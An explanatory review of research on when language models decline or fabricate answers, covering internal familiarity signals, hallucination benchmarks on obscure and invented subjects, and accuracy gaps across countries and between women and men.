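To decline at the right moment, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in Gemma 2 with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many signals, some of which respond to a single recognizable thing. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They labeled a subject known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and unknown if every answer was wrong.

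For all four kinds of subject, one signal was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men* activated the second.

The researchers then altered these signals while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B processed 100 questions about unknown subjects. The model declined almost every time when they strengthened the "unknown" signal, and far less often when they removed it. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly overall. In one case, though, it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player the researchers had made up, when the unaltered model had declined the question. A strong "known" signal can therefore lead a model to answer even when it has no facts about the subject, at least when researchers strengthen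 the signal artificially. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found both signals in the version of Gemma 2 that had not yet been trained as a chat assistant and had only learned to predict text. The chat training seems to have reused existing signals of familiarity for a new purpose. If so, the training text about a subject could influence both what the model recalls and whether it declines to answer. However, the experiment provides little direct evidence about thin coverage, because the researchers discarded every subject on which the model got exactly one fact right, and those are the subjects a model is most likely to know only a little about.

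These results would fit a model that declines by default unless a familiar name turns the refusal off, or one that answers by default unless an unfamiliar name triggers a refusal.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found something closer to the second arrangement in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that have no definite answer, along with passages that leave out the information needed for an answer. Before a model writes its first word, it gives a score to every fragment that could come first. The researchers took the highest-scoring fragment that could begin an answer and the highest-scoring one that could begin a refusal, and subtracted:

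$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{refusal}}$$

A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of Δ matched the model's behavior in 97.6 percent of cases. On average, Δ was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

The components in each of a model's layers push Δ up or down. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the strength of every component and found that typically only about 5 percent mattered to whether the model answered or declined. Components that favor answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that favor declining tend to be in later ones and are often too weak to reverse the earlier components' effect. Multiplying the output of the answer-favoring components by ten almost eliminated mistaken refusals, but multiplying the output of the refusal-favoring components by as much as 1,000 still left a substantial share of mistaken answers.

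The models still contained useful information about which questions they could not answer. A small program that read the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and declining 81 percent of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than the sign of Δ did. It also cut mistaken refusals from 32 to 13 percent, so its advantage did not come from declining more often.

The evidence does not settle which arrangement is correct. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how familiar a name was, and a question nobody can answer differs from one about a painter that the painter's gallery could answer. The "unknown" signal in Gemma 2 might also be active until a known name suppresses it, which would mean the model declines by default.

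### Obscure subjects and invented ones

If familiarity encourages a model to answer, a real but obscure subject could lead to more fabrication than a nonexistent one. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a larger study of long conversations. Its main test has 950 opening questions on law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims, and software looks up each source, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the citation is wrong or the source does not fully support the claim.

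By this strict standard, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60 percent without web search and about half that rate with web search. A true statement with a faulty citation counts against a model, so these rates can't be compared with rates from short questions.

In the programming questions, where the software checked for nonexistent packages and functions, GPT-5 hallucinated in 29 percent of responses about Python and 62 percent of those about Elixir, a much less widely used language with presumably thinner coverage. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 20 and 23 percent, so the hallucination rate can be only slightly higher for an uncommon language.

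On the research questions, GPT-5.2, with reasoning but no web search, got the reference wrong in 28 percent of claims, while in 74 percent the source did not support the claim. Fan and colleagues suggest that titles appear widely online, whereas a paper's detailed findings often appear only in its full text. A model may therefore have learned that a paper exists but little of what is in it.

High rates on such a demanding test could reflect invention or the difficulty of being exact. To separate the two, the researchers wrote 350 short questions. For art and for research papers, they wrote 50 questions about niche items and 50 about invented ones, using the same templates for both. The niche items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. For example, one question asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and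 another asks which gallery represents a nonexistent work by Aisha K. Belmonte. The remaining 150 questions, on geography, history and science, are not divided into niche and invented sets, so the comparison uses only the other 200.

In both fields, models did worse on the niche items and were more likely to decline questions about the invented ones. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.2 decline significantly more often, especially on niche items, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

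Fan and colleagues propose that a niche item often leaves some consistent trace in a model's training text, while an invented one leaves none. The model then has a small chance of guessing right about the niche item, and the usual tests reward it for trying. This explanation would fit the signals that Ferrando and colleagues found, but it remains a hypothesis because Fan and colleagues did not count how often each item appeared in the training text or examine the models' internal activity.

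If the hypothesis is right, thin coverage of a person can lead to more fabrication than no coverage. Suppose the biology professor's name appears in a conference program and two author lists. A model may connect her with ecology and invent her doctoral supervisor, whereas it might have declined to answer if her name had been absent from its training data. A three-sentence Wikipedia article could have the same effect if it made her name familiar without supplying the facts that people ask about. This is an inference, since none of these studies added text about a real person and measured whether refusals fell. Writing more about her should eventually help, because a model that has learned her supervisor's name can give it instead of guessing. The risk also depends on how readily a model declines to answer, as the contrast between GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Head-to-Tail* showed.

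### When the subject does not exist

Models do not reliably decline questions about invented subjects either. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of real terms and names to build 62,411 nonexistent ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Delta Air train crash". They kept only combinations with no match in a collection of more than three billion documents. They counted any reply that did not decline as a hallucination, since there was nothing true to report.

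On average, six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated on 33.4 percent of questions about what such a concept means and 16.2 percent of questions about whether it exists. A question about meaning assumes that the concept exists, and models often answer as if it does. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 7.3 percent of all questions, while Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 73.3 percent. Without Gemma 3, the averages fall to about 23 percent for questions about meaning and 10 percent for questions about existence.

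The problem persists in newer commercial models. On a smaller set of invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated on 42 percent of questions about what a term meant but only 6 percent of questions about whether it existed. Refusals can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen checked 64 refusals by hand and found false information about related subjects in 17 percent.

Jung and Gonen then compared invented concepts with rare real ones, which had no more than 15 matches in the same collection, and with common ones, which had at least 500. They calculated how often models declined to answer in 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. The rates for invented concepts were strongly correlated with those for rare concepts (0.78) but only weakly with those for common ones (0.31). Models also declined in similar ways for invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing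 uncertainty or suggesting that the user had meant something else. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests.

That correlation and the gap that Fan and colleagues found between niche and invented items can both be true, because a correlation shows whether two rates rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose three models decline 90, 70 and 50 percent of questions about invented concepts, and 50, 30 and 10 percent of those about rare ones. The two rates are perfectly correlated, yet every model answers questions about the rare concepts far more often.

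Some questions are also easier to guess at than others. A model can guess what "levamisole dermatitis" would mean from its parts, since levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin, but it cannot work out a painting's dimensions this way. This may explain why the six models Jung and Gonen tested hallucinated less when asked for a date (22 percent) than when asked for a meaning. The models also hallucinated more often about invented concepts that looked more plausible, although these correlations were weak, at about 0.2.

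Two of the six open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, were also in KGHaluBench, which allows a rough check. When Gemma 2 9B had no matching description of a real subject, it declined only about 4 percent of the time, but it declined 75 percent of questions about the meaning of invented concepts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 51 and 86 percent. Both models were much more likely to answer about real subjects they did not know than about invented ones, as Fan and colleagues' account would predict. However, the KGHaluBench prompts required 200 words and included a hint, such as a person's dates, which probably encouraged answers. The difference also cannot be as large for every model, because Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 87 percent of questions about the meaning of invented concepts and so could not do much worse on real ones.

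## Are answers about less documented countries less accurate?

If models recall less about subjects with little written about them, they should also make larger errors about countries that reference works cover poorly. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) ran the first systematic test of this in *WorldBench*. They asked 20 models released in 2023 for each country's figures on 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person, for a total of 2,225 questions per model. The World Bank publishes these statistics for nearly every country, so the questions about Chad were the same as those about Canada.

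A model that is off by one percent is nearly right, so the researchers did not simply mark answers right or wrong. They measured the absolute relative error between the model's answer *a* and the official figure *b*:

$$\text{error} = \frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

Suppose a country's unemployment rate is 5 percent and the model answers 8 percent. The difference is 3, and dividing it by the larger figure, 8, gives an error of 0.375. Errors range from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for the worst possible one.

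The mean error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 times as high. An error of 0.461 means that the smaller of the model's answer and the true figure is 54 percent of the larger. Errors also rose steadily as income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income. All 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between their best and worst regions, and Sub-Saharan Africa was the worst region for 15 of them.

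### How much of the gap is real?

Moayeri and colleagues left out 11.1 percent of the replies because their software could not extract a number, usually because the model had declined to answer or produced gibberish. If models decline more often on poor countries, the remaining replies are the higher-confidence ones, and the measured gap is too small. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026), an exploratory study, suggests such a pattern. It found that Llama 3 8B was especially likely to refuse questions about Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America, but it did not check whether the answers the model gave were correct.

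A model may also give a wrong figure without inventing it. It could repeat a United Nations figure that differs from the World Bank's, or one that was official when its training data ended but has since been revised, and poor countries may revise their statistics more heavily than rich ones. Moayeri and colleagues found that official figures from different years differed from the baseline they chose by only 5.6 percent on average, but they did not break this down by region. When they asked specifically for the 2021 figure, the mean error was still 0.440 for Sub-Saharan Africa and 0.336 for North America. Revisions and differences between sources could explain part of such a gap, but probably not most of it.

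The error measure may exaggerate the gap for some statistics. A model that overstates emissions by 0.3 tonnes per person has an error of 0.03 if the true figure is 10 tonnes, but 0.75 if it is 0.1 tonnes, as in some of the poorest countries. However, errors nearly always rose as income fell, whatever the statistic, and poor countries have higher figures for some statistics, such as maternal deaths.

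The prompt made a larger difference. It included a sample question and answer about Switzerland to show models the expected format. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test on the open models with Mali, a low-income country in West Africa, as the sample. The mean errors were as follows:

| Region | Switzerland as sample | Mali as sample |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.346 | 0.379 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.361 | 0.389 |
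| Latin America and Caribbean | 0.420 | 0.429 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| South Asia | 0.468 | 0.443 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.515 | 0.466 |

The gap between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa fell by about half, from 0.169 to 0.087, and Sub-Saharan Africa was no longer the worst region. The researchers call the reduction slight, and it is smaller when comparing medians, but it helps explain the errors. A model that had stored Niger's unemployment rate should give much the same answer whether the sample was about Mali or Switzerland. The open models apparently guessed many figures by adjusting the sample figure, and a Swiss figure is a worse starting point for Niger than for Denmark.

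Other results suggest that models were guessing. When asked the same question five times, models tended to vary their answers more for countries on which they made larger errors. The correlation was 0.75 for population but only 0.3 to 0.4 for most statistics. Models mentioned the World Bank in 650 replies, sometimes as the source of their figure, and the mean error in those replies was 0.465. Many errors about poor countries are therefore probably fabrications rather than outdated facts, although WorldBench did not count the two separately.

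### Newer models

The gap in accuracy on statistical questions persists in models released in 2026. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the questions concerned official demographic and health figures. In English, the models correctly answered an average of 20 percent of the questions about Nigeria and 49 to 50 percent of those about the other two countries. The three strongest models scored 66 to 79 percent on the British and American questions but no more than 29 percent on the Nigerian ones. Refusals counted as wrong, so these figures do not measure how often the models invented a number.

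The questions are more closely matched across countries than the sources are. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from one survey report published in 2025, possibly after some of the models' training cutoffs. Afolabi and colleagues argue that the report's recency is not the problem, because the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, but only three questions concern that census.

In a test of 6,689 English questions about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 26 percent of the questions about statistics, 96 percent of those about culture, and 98 percent of those about politics. The high scores on culture and politics suggest that, for a strong recent model, little of the gap between countries can remain for prominent facts such as capitals and leaders. The model will probably name Chad's leader correctly but may get the country's child mortality rate wrong.

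All these statistics are public. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models fail to learn them because they appear in tables inside PDF reports, while training collections are mostly prose. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit Kandpal and colleagues' finding that many documents about a subject help little if they don't contain the answer. A rich country's fertility rate also appears in news stories and encyclopedia articles, which gives a model more chances to learn it.

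Afolabi and colleagues also note that the United States has a much larger online presence than the United Kingdom, yet models scored about the same on both. They conclude that online prominence can't explain Nigeria's low score. This conclusion seems too strong, because both countries are very well documented and the benefit of more text may level off long before that point. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about countries with little coverage.

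### Events and lists

Accuracy on questions about events also varies by country. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) collected the news articles cited in Wikipedia's summaries of each country's year and had a model write questions about them. The test covers 22 countries, plus events of worldwide importance, from 2015 to April 2025. Across nine models, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for 12 of the countries than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. When the researchers counted only events before 2023, to allow for the models' training cutoffs, nine countries still trailed by 20 points or more.

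These gaps are differences in how often models answered correctly, since Almeida and colleagues, too, counted refusals as wrong. Some of the estimates rest on few questions. The test has 4,242 questions about the United Kingdom, but only 31 of its English questions about the Democratic Republic of the Congo concern events before 2023. The test also leaves out countries whose Wikipedia pages list very few events, which excludes much of Africa. Ruprechter and colleagues' results suggest that only the gravest events in poor countries get onto Wikipedia. If so, the questions about those countries may be easier than the ones about the United Kingdom, and the true gap may be wider.

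Accuracy on the earlier events had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a country's gross domestic product (GDP), but only 0.15 with its population. The abstract reports correlations above 0.7 with several measures of development, but these hold only for questions in each country's own language. In English, the correlations were 0.56 for GDP and 0.52 for the Human Development Index.

WorldBench also found little connection between a country's population and models' accuracy. Unlike TiEBe, it found only a weak connection with GDP (a correlation of −0.19 between GDP and error). The connection with output per worker was stronger (−0.40). Large economies may produce more events that foreign newspapers report, which would help models answer TiEBe's questions but not questions about a country's unemployment rate.

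*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions that each call for a list of facts. One question was which films won South Africa's Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. In the paper's example, a model named three of the four winners and added *Wonderlus*, which was nominated but did not win.

The score combines *precision*, the share of the model's items that are right, with *recall*, the share of the correct items that it named:

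$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here precision and recall are both 3/4, so the score is 75 percent. Invented items lower precision and omitted items lower recall, so either can cause a low score. A model gets no credit for declining to answer. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 percent overall.

Scores were lowest for African and Asian content and higher for Europe and North America. But for most models, South America had the highest scores of any region outside the United States, even though an audit cited in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found that, on average, less than 0.2 percent of the data in training datasets came from South America. However, the audit counted where data originated, and people elsewhere write a good deal about Brazil, the subject of 120 of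 the roughly 180 South American questions. Every model also scored highest on travel questions and lowest on lifestyle questions, so a continent's score may depend partly on the topics of its questions. Most of the sample is about the United States, and the African questions are mainly about Egypt and South Africa, so ListQA provides little evidence about the least documented countries on any continent.

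Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also warn that they asked every question in English, while much of the writing about non-English-speaking countries is in local languages. The low scores for Africa and Asia therefore mix gaps in knowledge of a region with gaps in English text about it.

In a further experiment, nine of the models received the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Their scores rose by 34 to 65 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6 to 84.7 percent, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B from 16.0 to 80.5 percent. The models could mostly read and arrange the facts, but could not recall them. Since every question came from a Wikipedia table, the low African and Asian scores must have a cause other than gaps in Wikipedia, such as how seldom the rest of the training text repeats those facts.

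Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did not report these gains by continent, so their experiment does not show whether the regional gap closed. One hint comes from WorldBench, where a model from Cohere had a mean error of 0.416 without web search and 0.231 with it. The gap between income groups also shrank, from 0.15 to 0.02.

### Scholars and their coauthors

The regional pattern is much less clear when the questions are about individual people. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, chose 1,596 researchers from eight world regions and ten academic fields, half highly cited and half little cited. They asked three models, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B, to list each researcher's main coauthors. They then used OpenAlex and Google Scholar to measure the share of real coauthors' surnames that appeared in each list.

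Fame had a clear effect. With OpenAlex as the reference, DeepSeek R1 recovered 70 percent of the surnames for highly cited researchers and 35 percent for little-cited ones. With Google Scholar, it recovered 21 and 9 percent. Region had no consistent effect. The advantage of highly cited researchers was strongest in North America for DeepSeek R1, in South and Central America for Mixtral, and in East and Southeast Asia for Llama. For DeepSeek R1, the advantage in Sub-Saharan Africa was statistically significant with OpenAlex but not quite with Google Scholar.

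Kalhor and Mashhadi interpret a small difference between famous and obscure researchers as a sign of fairer representation, but it could equally mean that a model recalls both groups badly. The two databases also overlap little, and OpenAlex lists 172 coauthors per researcher on average while Google Scholar lists 15. The matching was lenient, so a model would get credit for "Cheng" if the real coauthor was "Chen". Under the strictest matching they tried, DeepSeek R1's score fell from 70 percent to 33 percent. Lenient matching probably produces more false matches for some regions' surnames than for others, which makes regional comparisons especially uncertain.

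Kalhor and Mashhadi's study also does not measure fabrication. They removed the clearest inventions, which were lists with no support in the databases, along with replies in which the model declined to answer.

### Does coverage predict accuracy country by country?

No published study appears to have regressed each country's accuracy on the number of Wikipedia articles about it, their page views, or its share of web text, which would be the obvious way to connect these errors to coverage gaps. TiEBe and WorldBench used economic indicators instead. Rich countries also get more coverage, so these correlations can't separate the effect of coverage from the effects of other factors associated with wealth.

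The closest country-level analysis is in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026). Models predicted opinions more accurately for countries with more internet users and higher income per head. Depending on the model, internet use explained 8 to 24 percent of the variation in error between countries, and income explained 11 to 27 percent. But predicting opinions is different from recalling facts, and the number of people online is only a rough guide to how much text exists about a country.

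Studies that did measure coverage compared cities or languages, not countries. *CityBench* (2024) reports that models were good at locating street photographs from New York, London and Paris but bad at locating those from Shanghai, Cape Town and Nairobi, which had far fewer Google and Wikipedia entries. These six cities were picked for their results, so they are only an illustration. *Polyglot or Not?* (2023) found that an early Llama model recalled more facts in languages whose Wikipedia articles mentioned more of the subjects in the test, with a strong correlation (0.78) across languages.

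For individual people, the link was weak. *Same question, different history* (2026) examined which of several rival claimants models name when questioned in twelve languages. The size of a claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with how often models named that person. After allowing for whether the question was in the claimant's national language, article size had no statistically significant effect. The length of one article may be a poor measure of how much people write about someone. Attention may be a better one, since page views correlated strongly with recall in Li's test of everyday facts.

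*Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (2022) came close to testing what happens when a country gets more coverage, which correlations can't show. The researchers continued training BERT, an early language model, on additional text about selected countries, and its accuracy on those countries improved. The task was to predict hidden words in text, which is much easier than recalling a figure from a Nigerian health survey.

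## Do models know less about women than about comparable men?

Researchers can compare women and men more fairly than countries, because citation records let them match people with similar achievements. Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) did this for 100,000 physicists listed in OpenAlex in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only each physicist's name and asked for the person's research areas, affiliations, main collaborators and major contributions. They also instructed each model to reply "Not recognized" if it did not know the person. Software then compared each profile with the record and counted the physicist as recognized only if the two agreed on gender and region and closely matched on names, collaborators and publications.

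The models recognized very few of the physicists, and a smaller share of the women than of the men. The table gives these shares in percent. The adjusted figures are a statistical model's predictions for women and men with the same citations, number of publications and career stage:

| | Women, raw | Men, raw | Women, adjusted | Men, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 2.79 | 1.52 | 2.34 |
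| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.45 | 1.27 | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Has a Wikipedia page | 0.64 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.07 |

Before adjustment, Claude recognized men 3.5 times as often as women. After adjustment, Claude and GPT-4o still recognized men about 1.5 times as often, and Gemini about twice as often. All three gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The gap in Wikipedia pages disappeared after adjustment. Women were 0.05 percentage points more likely than comparable men to have a page, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.57).

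Most of these physicists are obscure. Among those with at least 10,000 citations, Claude recognized 71 percent of the men and 57 percent of the women, GPT-4o recognized 52 and 41 percent, and DeepSeek-V3, an open model added for this comparison, recognized 81 and 70 percent. At this level, the difference between men and women grows from less than 1 percentage point to between 9 and 14. Liu and colleagues say that the gap shrinks, which is true of the ratio. The larger difference matters because people presumably ask about eminent physicists more often than obscure ones.

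GPT-4o also recognized a smaller share of highly cited women than of highly cited men in education, social science and health science. But the margins of error are wide and none of these three differences is statistically significant by itself, so the finding is firm only for physics.

### Copying Wikipedia does not explain the gap

A model that recognized every physicist with a Wikipedia page and nobody else would have the adjusted recognition rates in the bottom row of the table, and no gender gap. Real models don't match Wikipedia's coverage this exactly, but if their gap came from which people Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia should have a gap of similar size. The published p-value implies that men's advantage in having a page is at most about 0.1 percentage points. It would have to be about 0.4 points to match Claude's ratio.

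Schellekens and colleagues concluded in 2019 that female scholars need to achieve more than men for equal recognition on Wikipedia, but coverage may have changed since then, as it did for American biologists. Liu and colleagues' study is also the better comparison here because it measured Wikipedia and the models on the same physicists.

Even if women have as many pages as comparable men, their pages could contain less or be read less. The census of American biology departments found no sign of this. Bayer and Czarking0 report that women's pages drew as many views and edits as those of men with similar records. *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* (Dolan, 2026) adds that the women's pages were available in as many languages. The pattern may be different in physics.

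The rest of the training text is a likelier source of the difference. Newspapers, interviews and conference pages may mention men more often than women with similar citation records. Liu and colleagues did not count these mentions, but they propose doing so with models whose training text is public.

The checking procedure may also have widened the gap. The prompt did not ask for the physicist's gender, but a profile had to match the recorded gender to pass. A profile with the right research areas and collaborators could therefore fail because it called a woman "he". A model that assumes physicists are men would make this mistake mostly about women. The paper does not report how many profiles failed for this reason.

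Liu and colleagues also did not adjust for subfield. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to name physicists and checked the names against American Physical Society records. Women are 32 percent of authors in physics education research, which has about 1,000 authors, and 14 percent in condensed matter and materials physics, which has about 86,000. Most of the models were worse at naming real authors in the smaller field. If women more often work in small fields, part of the apparent gender gap may come from field size.

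Liu and colleagues also reversed the question, giving a model a physicist's field and institutions and asking for the name. It named 26 percent of the women and 27 percent of the men. When it was also given publication titles, it named 47 percent of the women and 42 percent of the men. The estimates for women are uncertain by about 12 points either way, so a gap could still exist. But the result raises the possibility that models have stored facts about women that they fail to recall when given only a name, much as Calderon and colleagues found for obscure subjects in general.

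The regional results fit the copying account better. With the same adjustments, Claude recognized 3.3 percent of physicists in North America, 2.3 percent in Western Europe, 0.9 percent in Africa and 0.8 percent in Asia. The shares with a Wikipedia page follow a similar pattern, at 1.6 percent in North America, 1.1 percent in Western Europe and about 0.6 percent in both Africa and Asia. The low recognition rate for Asia may be partly due to the prompt, because many Asian physicists share a name with other researchers, and an accurate profile of a namesake fails the check.

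### Later tests

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) reduced the namesake problem by giving each person's role, institution and field along with the name. They tested 36 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They counted a person as recognized if the model's reply contained at least one specific, true fact that could not be guessed from the prompt. On average, the models recognized male computer science professors 8.5 percentage points more often than female ones (p = 0.004; 252 men and 77 women).

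Men's advantage was 2.5 and 5.5 points in two groups of little-known researchers, and about 1.5 points among writers and comedians. None of these differences was statistically significant. The gaps were much larger for actors (21 points) and athletes (27 points), but Li and Shi attribute them to the men in their sample being more famous than the women.

The same could be true of the professors. The comparison does not adjust for citations or seniority, so it resembles Liu and colleagues' raw figures more than their adjusted ones. Li and Shi also inferred gender from first names with software that could not classify most Chinese and Korean names, so the results mainly concern people with Western names.

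Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna about 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia. The models recognized 93 to 99 percent of them, which leaves little room for a gap between women and men among the most famous people.

Studies of whom models recommend have mixed results. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that the authors whose papers three models recommended did not differ significantly from the real mix of authors in gender, race or country. The six models that Barolo and colleagues tested roughly reproduced the gender mix of physicists on record, though with somewhat too many men, but four of them named only men when asked for the five most influential physicists. These studies measure visibility, and a model that names the right proportion of women can still get the facts of their lives wrong.

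### What a new Wikipedia page changes

Models recognize physicists who have a Wikipedia page much more often than those who don't, though Wikipedia may not explain the gender gap. After adjustment for citations, publications and career stage, the recognition rate for physicists with a page was 9.7 percentage points higher for Claude, 10.9 for Gemini and 7.2 for GPT-4o.

People with pages may also be better known in ways that citations miss, so Liu and colleagues looked for a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control create a comparison. They found 53 physicists whose pages appeared between the training cutoffs of Claude 3 (October 2023, by their dating) and Claude 3.5 (April 2024). Only the newer model could have learned from those pages. They compared the 53 with similar physicists by a method called *inverse probability weighting*, which first estimates each person's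 chance *p* of getting a page from details such as citations and career stage. In its standard form, the method then calculates

$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{page}} - \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here *Y* is 1 if the model recognizes the physicist and 0 if it does not. The first term is the average for those who got a page, and the sums cover those who did not. Someone with a 50 percent chance of getting a page has a weight of 1, and someone with a 10 percent chance a weight of 1/9. The weighted comparison group therefore resembles the people who got pages.

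The estimated effect was 27 percentage points (95 percent interval, 17 to 37), or about 14 of the 53 physicists. This is much larger than the 9.7 points for Claude in the whole sample, but the two figures need not conflict. Most of the 100,000 physicists are so obscure that a model might not recognize them even if they had a page, while the 53 were prominent enough for someone to write about them.

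That prominence is also the experiment's main weakness. Editors often write a page because someone has won a prize or appeared in the news, and the same event produces other text that the newer model could have learned from. Weighting by citations and career stage does not remove this effect. Liu and colleagues also do not report how many of the 53 the older model, Claude 3, recognized before the pages existed. If it recognized more of them than of the comparison group, the pages do not account for all of the 27 points.

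Newer models also recognize more people overall. Li and Shi found that recognition of established groups rose by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points with each additional year in a model's training cutoff, even when the groups included people who had been famous for decades. The comparison group corrects for this only if recognition improved equally in both groups, and it could well improve more for people who are just becoming prominent. Among little-known researchers, Li and Shi found that having a Wikipedia page explained only about 10 percent of the variation in recognition, compared with about 22 percent for the h-index. The natural experiment is good evidence that these 53 physicists were easier to recognize than their peers, but weaker evidence that their Wikipedia pages were the reason.

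### Recognition and fabrication

Liu and colleagues measured recognition, so their results don't show how often a model fabricates. The biology professor would count as unrecognized whether a model declined to answer or invented a childhood in Duluth for her.

Models may fabricate less about a group they recognize less often, if they also decline to answer about that group more often. By the adjusted figures, Claude failed to recognize about 985 of every 1,000 women and 977 of every 1,000 comparable men. If it had declined to profile 900 of those women and 700 of those men, it would have given false profiles of the other 85 women and 277 men. Different refusal rates could produce more false profiles of women than of men, and the published figures are consistent with either case.

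An appendix to the paper gives some evidence that false profiles were common. It lists "match rates" of 14.4 percent for Claude, 10.4 percent for Gemini and 3.0 percent for GPT-4o, but doesn't make clear what they are percentages of. They are too high to be the share of all physicists that each model recognized. If they are shares of the profiles that each model offered, most of those profiles failed the check, either because the model invented details or because it described someone else with the same name.

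Li and Shi's scoring has the same limitation. When models attempted an answer instead of declining, about a third of the replies contained no qualifying fact. Some were confident inventions, and others only repeated or elaborated on the prompt. Li and Shi do not break these replies down by gender.

An older study did separate the two outcomes. Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who had founded certain companies, who had won the Oscars for best actor and best actress, and who had won each Nobel Prize. They divided the answers that did not give the right person into two parts:

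$$\text{miss rate} = \text{hallucination rate} + \text{declination rate}$$

The hallucination rate here is the share of replies that gave a wrong name, and the declination rate is the share in which the model declined to answer. With the models set to be least random, the miss rates were as follows, in percent:

| People | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
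| Company founders | 94.0 | 95.0 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Oscar winners | 37.5 | 29.2 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Nobel laureates | 24.1 | 35.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

GPT-3.5 missed actresses more often than actors, but it missed female Nobel laureates less often than male ones. Prominence may explain the reversal. On average, the female laureates had 3.6 times as many Google results as the male ones, while the actresses had 17 percent fewer than the actors. GPT-4 had much lower miss rates, which left little difference between male and female Oscar winners.

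GPT-4 missed female founders less often than male founders, but when asked about companies founded by women, it gave wrong names more often and declined to answer less often. A study that measured only recognition would have concluded that the model served women better. Rhue and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may fit what Fan and colleagues proposed for niche subjects, that brief mentions in the training text encourage a model to guess.

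The wrong names also tended to be male. In law and policy, women were more than half of the founders but only about 20 percent of the names the models returned. The Nobel questions had the opposite pattern, partly because GPT-4 kept naming Marie Curie for physics prizes she did not win.

These models are several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on current models by counting false statements in biographies of women and comparable men. The evidence that models recognize fewer women in physics is fairly strong, but it is unknown whether they also fabricate more about women.

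### People outside the two recorded categories

Even less is known about non-binary people. Liu and colleagues report results only for women and men. Rhue and colleagues used two categories based on sex assigned at birth, and note that this leaves out part of the gender spectrum. Li and Shi dropped people with unisex names. Barolo and colleagues found that models named too few people in a third category, "neutral". But that category consists of people whose first names are common among both women and men, and most of these people may well be women or men.

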